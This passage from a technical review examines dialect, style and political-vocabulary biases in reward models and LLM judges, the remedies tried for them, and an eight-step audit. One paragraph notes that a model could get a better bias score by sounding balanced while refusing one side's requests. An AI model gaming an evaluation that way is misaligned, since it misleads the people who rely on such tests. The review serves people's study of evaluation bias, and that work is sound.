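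Other studies that follow a model through its training also find large changes before any preference data is used. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They counted the requests for which the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. The share was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training with DPO, and 51.5% after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. Preference training narrowed the model's choices, but less than supervised fine-tuning did. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), age bias in an Olmo model's hiring judgements worsened during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards.

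Neither study tested dialect, but they are a reason not to assume the preference model causes every bias that appears between a base model and a finished assistant.

### How laboratories test for political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests the company's models on questions that range from neutral to emotionally charged. The models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and were moderately biased on charged ones. When they were biased, they mostly presented political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or escalated the user's charged language. OpenAI measured about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

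This test varies wording, but a charged question usually contains more assumptions than a neutral one. For example, asking why politicians "let criminals flood in" assumes that they do. A model may therefore be responding to content as well as tone, as with some of the POLI-SHIFT questions.

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025. Its Paired Prompts test, published in November 2025, gives a model the same kind of request from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, and its partner for an essay against them. Neither company's test appears to put one side's position into the other side's vocabulary, so neither can separate a preference for a position from a preference for its usual wording.

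Both tests also rely on LLM judges, which may have the biases the tests are meant to detect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its usual grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model could therefore get a better score by sounding balanced while refusing one side's requests.

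### Working backwards from behaviour

A finished model's behaviour doesn't reveal what its reward model preferred. Suppose an assistant uses formal wording 88% of the time, and β is 5. Under the ideal formula, each row of this table would produce that result.

| Formal wording before training | Reward gap in favour of formal wording | Formal wording after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.4 | 88% |
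| 88% | 0 | 88% |
| 98% | −0.4 | 88% |

In the last row, the reward model prefers casual wording, but the assistant remains formal because its starting model was even more so. With access to both models, one can rearrange the formula to estimate the gap:

reward gap = (log odds after − log odds before) / β.

This works only if training on the reward model was the only step between the two models. If the "before" model is the base model, the estimate also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning. If neither model writes in AAL, their ordinary answers won't show how the reward model scores it.

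Hofmann and colleagues tested what a model predicts about writers, not how a reward model scores answers. A reward model could give low scores both to answers in AAL and to answers that insult AAL speakers. An assistant trained with that reward model might avoid the dialect while speaking well of its speakers.

A direct test would need the reward model and the versions of the assistant from just before and just after training on the reward model's scores. Researchers could measure the reward gap between AAL and mainstream versions of the same answers, then check whether the assistant's odds of producing each version changed by the amount the gap predicts. The same test would work for "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison for opinions about countries, but no published study appears to have done so for dialect or political vocabulary.

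## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Retraining can make a preference model much less sensitive to misleading wording, usually with small losses elsewhere. But most trials of retraining and other remedies concern length, formatting, confidence or identity statements. The few trials on dialect tested language models that rate tweets or continue a text, not reward models that score answers. No published trial appears to cover political vocabulary in a preference model. Some remedies also work by training the model to penalize a cue, which would be a bad way to treat a dialect.

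### Adding rewritten examples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried counterfactual data augmentation, which adds rewritten answers to a reward model's training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models on pairs of the original chosen answer and the altered rejected one, along with some ordinary comparisons.

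Across the five features, average miscalibration (how often a model disagrees with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' and people's skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection.

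The design makes overcorrection likely. Suppose a reward model's score is c × quality + j × jargon. In each new pair, the chosen answer is one unit better in quality and the rejected answer has one unit more jargon, so the reward gap is c − j. Training can widen this gap by making j negative. If the better answer had the jargon in half of the pairs, the gap in those would be c + j, and the total penalty for the two kinds of pair,

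−log σ(c − j) − log σ(c + j),

would be smallest at j = 0. One-sided examples therefore teach a reward model to dislike a feature, while balanced examples teach it to ignore the feature. Dislike was roughly the right lesson for jargon, since people usually preferred the plainer answer. It was the wrong one for lists, where the models already agreed fairly well with people. Adding AAL only to rejected answers would teach a reward model to penalise it.

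Kumar and colleagues balanced identity prefixes, such as "I am a woman," across their training data. They made three copies of each training comparison and put randomly chosen prefixes on the two answers, so a prefix was as likely to go with the better answer as with the worse one. The retrained Llama 2 7B models showed almost no consistent preference for one group's prefix over another's, and the prefixes affected accuracy much less. Overall accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary reward models.

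The protection carried over only partly to new prefixes. Training on race prefixes reduced the effect of gender prefixes, but by less than training on gender prefixes did. The retrained models also clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues see this as an improved ability to recognise irrelevant information, but it is not obvious why training on random prefixes would teach that. A reward model with this preference might give a lower score to a writer who has a good reason to mention being a nurse.

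### Training judges on tempting wrong answers

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible but wrong answers that emphasised a misleading cue, such as a confident tone or a citation. GPT-4o then checked whether the original chosen answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed. They trained LLM judges and reward models on the rest, mixed with ordinary comparisons.

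Their main measure is the share of originally correct judgements that a cue reverses. The table compares judges trained with and without the new answers. JudgeBench is a separate benchmark of difficult comparisons with clear right answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | New wrong answers in training | Judgements reversed | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
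| Qwen 2.5 7B, LLM judge | No | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LLM judge | Yes | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | No | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | Yes | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | No | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Yes | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

The reward models trained with the new answers also used a different training objective, but the new answers reduced reversals more. Adding these answers to Qwen's ordinary training reduced reversals from 33.3% to 14.4%, while changing the objective alone reduced them to 30.4%.

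Scores fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on the pairs without cues and by 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench, but changed by less than a point on RewardBench. For the LLM judge, increasing the new examples from one for every four ordinary comparisons to equal numbers left reversals at 11.9% and lowered its score on RMB, another general benchmark, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

The retrained judges were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate with the cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate either way. In most of the test pairs, the cue is on the worse answer, as it was in training, so these judges may have learned that a confident tone or a citation signals a bad answer. The rewriting might instead have made the better answers easier to recognise. Putting the same cues on the better answers would help distinguish these explanations.

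### Editing a reward model without retraining it

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the last layer of a reward model, which turns its internal state h into a score, w·h + b. They estimate a direction C along which the internal state changes with some attribute, such as length or confidence, and remove part of that direction from the weights:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

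(The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct without requiring data on which answers people preferred.

On one benchmark, built from public arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice, the edit raised the average accuracy of five reward models from about 33% to 51%. This was better than either of two retraining methods, but about the same as guessing. The edit seems to have removed much of the influence of style without making the models good at judging responses on anything else.

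This kind of correction can also remove sensitivity to content. Suppose a reward model gives content a weight of 1 and formality a weight of 0.5, and the two have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6 in the data. The direction that varies with formality is then C = (0.6, 1), because formal answers also tend to have better content. With λ = 1, the weights become about 0.51 for content and −0.31 for formality. Scores no longer correlate with formality across the dataset because the penalty on formality offsets the higher scores that formal answers get for their better content, so rewriting an answer more formally without changing its content would now lower its score.

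Liu and colleagues guard against this by using controlled rewrites to help identify each attribute and by limiting λ so that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't fall too far. But limiting the drop in average accuracy may not protect a dialect that rarely appears in those comparisons.

### Trials on dialect

Kondapally and colleagues came closest to correcting a dialect penalty in a grader. They trained a language model to give AAL versions of tweets the same ratings it had given the mainstream English versions. When Llama 3.1 8B rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the gap on some traits, such as sophistication. The improvement was inconsistent when the model saw both versions side by side. Prompts meant to reduce the bias often helped too, but their effect varied from run to run.

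Using the mainstream ratings as the target assumes that those ratings are right. If the model rates the mainstream version too high because it sounds educated, the training teaches it to rate the AAL version too high as well. The model then treats the two dialects more equally, but its ratings are no more accurate.

Another trial, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested whether six language models were more likely to continue text in African American Language (AAL) in AAL or in mainstream English. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it runs, improved the match with AAL by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 for instructions alone and 5 to 10 for instructions with examples. But this test measures whether a model matches the dialect of its context, whereas a grader would need to give both versions of an answer the same score.

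A fixed bonus for AAL wouldn't work for reward models in general, because Yang found gaps in both directions. A bonus that corrected the Skywork Qwen models would worsen the imbalance in an Ai2 model that already scored answers higher after AAL questions.

### Better prompts for LLM judges

Developers who use a commercial LLM as a judge can rarely retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared several such changes on five judges. The style test used answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with people on 400 ordinary comparisons.

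| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, step-by-step reasoning | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined method requires step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the verdicts differ, it records a tie.

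The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both judges still strongly favoured markdown.

Recording a tie can also discard a correct verdict. On a benchmark of misleading pairs where one answer was clearly better, the combined method reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

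Some preference for markdown may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read. Soumik and one volunteer chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Four of the five judges chose it much more often, 73% to 97% of the time, though two people are too few to establish how much preference is appropriate.

Soumik did not test formal against casual wording. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, two LLM graders penalised informal essays even when told to ignore style, so that instruction alone is probably not enough to remove the bias.

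### Adjusting the ranking instead of the judge

A leaderboard can correct for style after people or models have voted. The usual method adds style to the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·z),

where r_A and r_B are the assistants' ratings, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ measures how much that difference affects votes. Suppose A wins 62% of votes against B, a gap of 0.5. If A's longer answers account for 0.4 of that, the adjusted gap is 0.1, and A would be expected to win only 52% of votes if the answers were equally long.

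According to *RSI Arena* (2026), this has been the default ranking on Arena.ai, a site where people vote between assistants' answers, since May 2025. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that length affected votes more than markdown features did. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) reports that controlling for only one of length, headings, lists and bold type could worsen results on other measures, and that controlling for all four worked better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on French answers, also controls for the variety of words in an answer, which is closer to register than length or formatting is.

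This method estimates the effect of style from ordinary answers, so it has the same weakness as comparing average scores. If longer answers win because they contain more information, the adjustment may remove credit for that information. The method would also be hard to use for dialect, because assistants nearly always answer in mainstream English, which leaves too little variation to estimate an effect. It corrects the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes could still learn the bias.

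### Penalties, ties and rubrics

Some training methods try to stop a reward model from using a specific cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalizes the model when its internal representations are distributed differently for, say, short and long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors that should not, such as length or style.

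Penalising a reward model when its score distributions for formal and casual answers differ can make a fair model worse. If formal answers are correct more often, a model that responds only to correctness will score them higher on average. Forcing the distributions to match would make the model less accurate or push it to favour casual answers. Comparing formal and casual answers only when they are equally correct would avoid this, but the developer would need to know which answers are correct.

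*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model to respond to differences that should matter and ignore those that shouldn't. In some examples, two answers differ in one quality that should matter, and the label marks the better one. Other examples pair two answers to the same question with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Since neither answer is useful for the unrelated question, the model learns not to reward their other differences. However, it might learn to ignore style only when both answers are irrelevant, so for dialect it would help to add pairs of AAL and mainstream versions of a good answer, labeled as ties.

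The reward can also be a weighted sum of scores on a written list of behaviours. Gaebler and colleagues fitted such weights to an LLM's preferences and found a positive weight on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, although the written principles guiding the LLM discouraged it. Because the weight was visible, they could penalise it. Strong penalties reduced the effect of a question's framing to below its level in the comparison models, though the user's stated opinion still had some influence.

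They also tried restricting the weights on desirable behaviours to zero or above and those on undesirable behaviours to zero or below, but left the two items on political argument unrestricted. A rubric without a dialect item gives the model less opportunity to learn a dialect penalty from the preference labels. But a person or model still has to score items such as clarity, and could give AAL lower scores on them.

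### When ignoring wording loses information

The main difficulty with all these methods is that wording is sometimes part of the content. A reward model that ignores hedges can't reward the ones that fit the evidence, so training on its scores wouldn't teach an assistant to express doubt when doubt is justified.

Rewriting both answers into one register before judging them creates a similar problem. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes prompts for rewriting sentences from peer reviews in this way. One prompt requires the content to be "fully preserved" but also bans modal hedges such as "may". A stricter prompt turns a recommendation to add ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) into the statement "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." This loses the recommendation, because a reviewer can note that the experiments are absent without thinking they should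 be added.

Telling a language model to preserve the writer's voice only partly reduces how much it changes the style of a text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal narratives. Across 13 markers of style, the average change had an effect size of 1.11 with a prompt to improve the text and 1.16 with a prompt only to rewrite it. With an instruction to preserve the writer's voice, it was 0.76, which is still large.

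Rewriting answers into a common register would also introduce most of its errors into answers written in AAL. An answer already in mainstream English would stay almost unchanged, while an AAL answer could lose meanings such as the "usually" that "be" conveys in "He be funny". Zhou, Luo and colleagues used a prompt to rewrite two exam answers in the judge's own style so that they differed only in the answer given. That can work when the answer is one fact, but in an argument about rent control the reasons are spread through the whole text.

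These problems are a reason to use invariance selectively, not to abandon it. A developer can train a model to ignore dialect and irrelevant identity statements while training it to prefer hedges that match the evidence. For disputed political terms, a more modest aim is training data in which each side's terms appear equally often in good and bad arguments for both positions. Phan and colleagues train assistants to be more politically consistent, and they grade each answer by comparing it with a left-wing and a right-wing example. Their grading instructions count framing and word choice as part of the slant, so a better score wouldn't show whether the vocabulary or the position had changed.

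Another way to reduce the bias is to score every answer in more than one register and average the results. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to anything in mainstream English. If it scores a mainstream version and an African American Language (AAL) version of every answer, each average rises by 0.1, so the preference doesn't affect how the answers compare. This works even with a biased judge, but it doubles the scoring and needs accurate translation into AAL, which language models often do badly. Averaging is therefore more practical for formal and casual English than for AAL.

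### More varied annotators

Mire and colleagues note that the people who supply preference data often don't represent users, and call for work with AAL-speaking communities on how models should behave. More varied annotators could recognise correct AAL sentences that others would take for mistakes. But adding a few such annotators to a large pool may have little effect on the pooled score. If 90% of annotators choose the mainstream version of an answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% choose it 40% of the time, the whole pool still chooses it 58% of the time. Developers might need to give these annotators more weight on AAL texts, or instruct everyone to judge content separately from style. AAL speakers may also disagree about what they want from an assistant, so a small group of them can't decide for the rest.

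### An audit in eight steps

1. **Decide what should matter.** Before scoring anything, list the cues to test and say whether the model should ignore each one, respond to it, or treat two sides equally. Dialect usually belongs in the first group, hedging in the second and loaded political terms in the third.

2. **Collect questions with a better and a worse answer.** Use about 400 from the model's real work, including essays and advice as well as maths.

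3. **Write each answer in both wordings.** For AAL, start with answers by AAL speakers, then translate them into mainstream English and back. For tone, the prompts in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) are a useful model, since they tell the rewriter to keep every number and leave factual mistakes uncorrected. Repeat part of the test with another rewriter.

4. **Check the meaning and add controls.** Ask speakers of the dialect, or people from both political sides, whether the versions make the same claims. Include a harmless change of wording, some unusual spellings unrelated to any dialect, and a factual error for comparison.

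5. **Test every combination.** Put the cue on neither answer, on the better one, on the worse one and on both. Have LLM judges rate the answers singly and side by side, in both orders. The invented accuracies below show how to read the results for AAL.

| The model's reaction to AAL | AAL on neither | AAL on better answer | AAL on worse answer | AAL on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
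| Penalises it | 80% | 71% | 87% | 80% |
| Rewards it | 80% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| Misunderstands it | 80% | 74% | 74% | 68% |

With 400 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. Results by topic are also useful, since opposite gaps can cancel in an overall average.

6. **Look for cues nobody listed.** *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's choices, then collects explanations that seem unrelated to quality. Treat these as suspicions and test each with new rewrites.

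7. **Apply a fix and repeat the test on new material.** If the model penalised AAL before and rewards it afterwards, the fix went too far. Check that the model still prefers justified hedges and catches factual errors, and compare its general accuracy with the original's.

8. **Test the assistant as well.** Compare versions from just before and just after training on the reward model's scores, including how well they answer AAL speakers. Repeat the audit whenever the base model, preference data or judging prompt changes.
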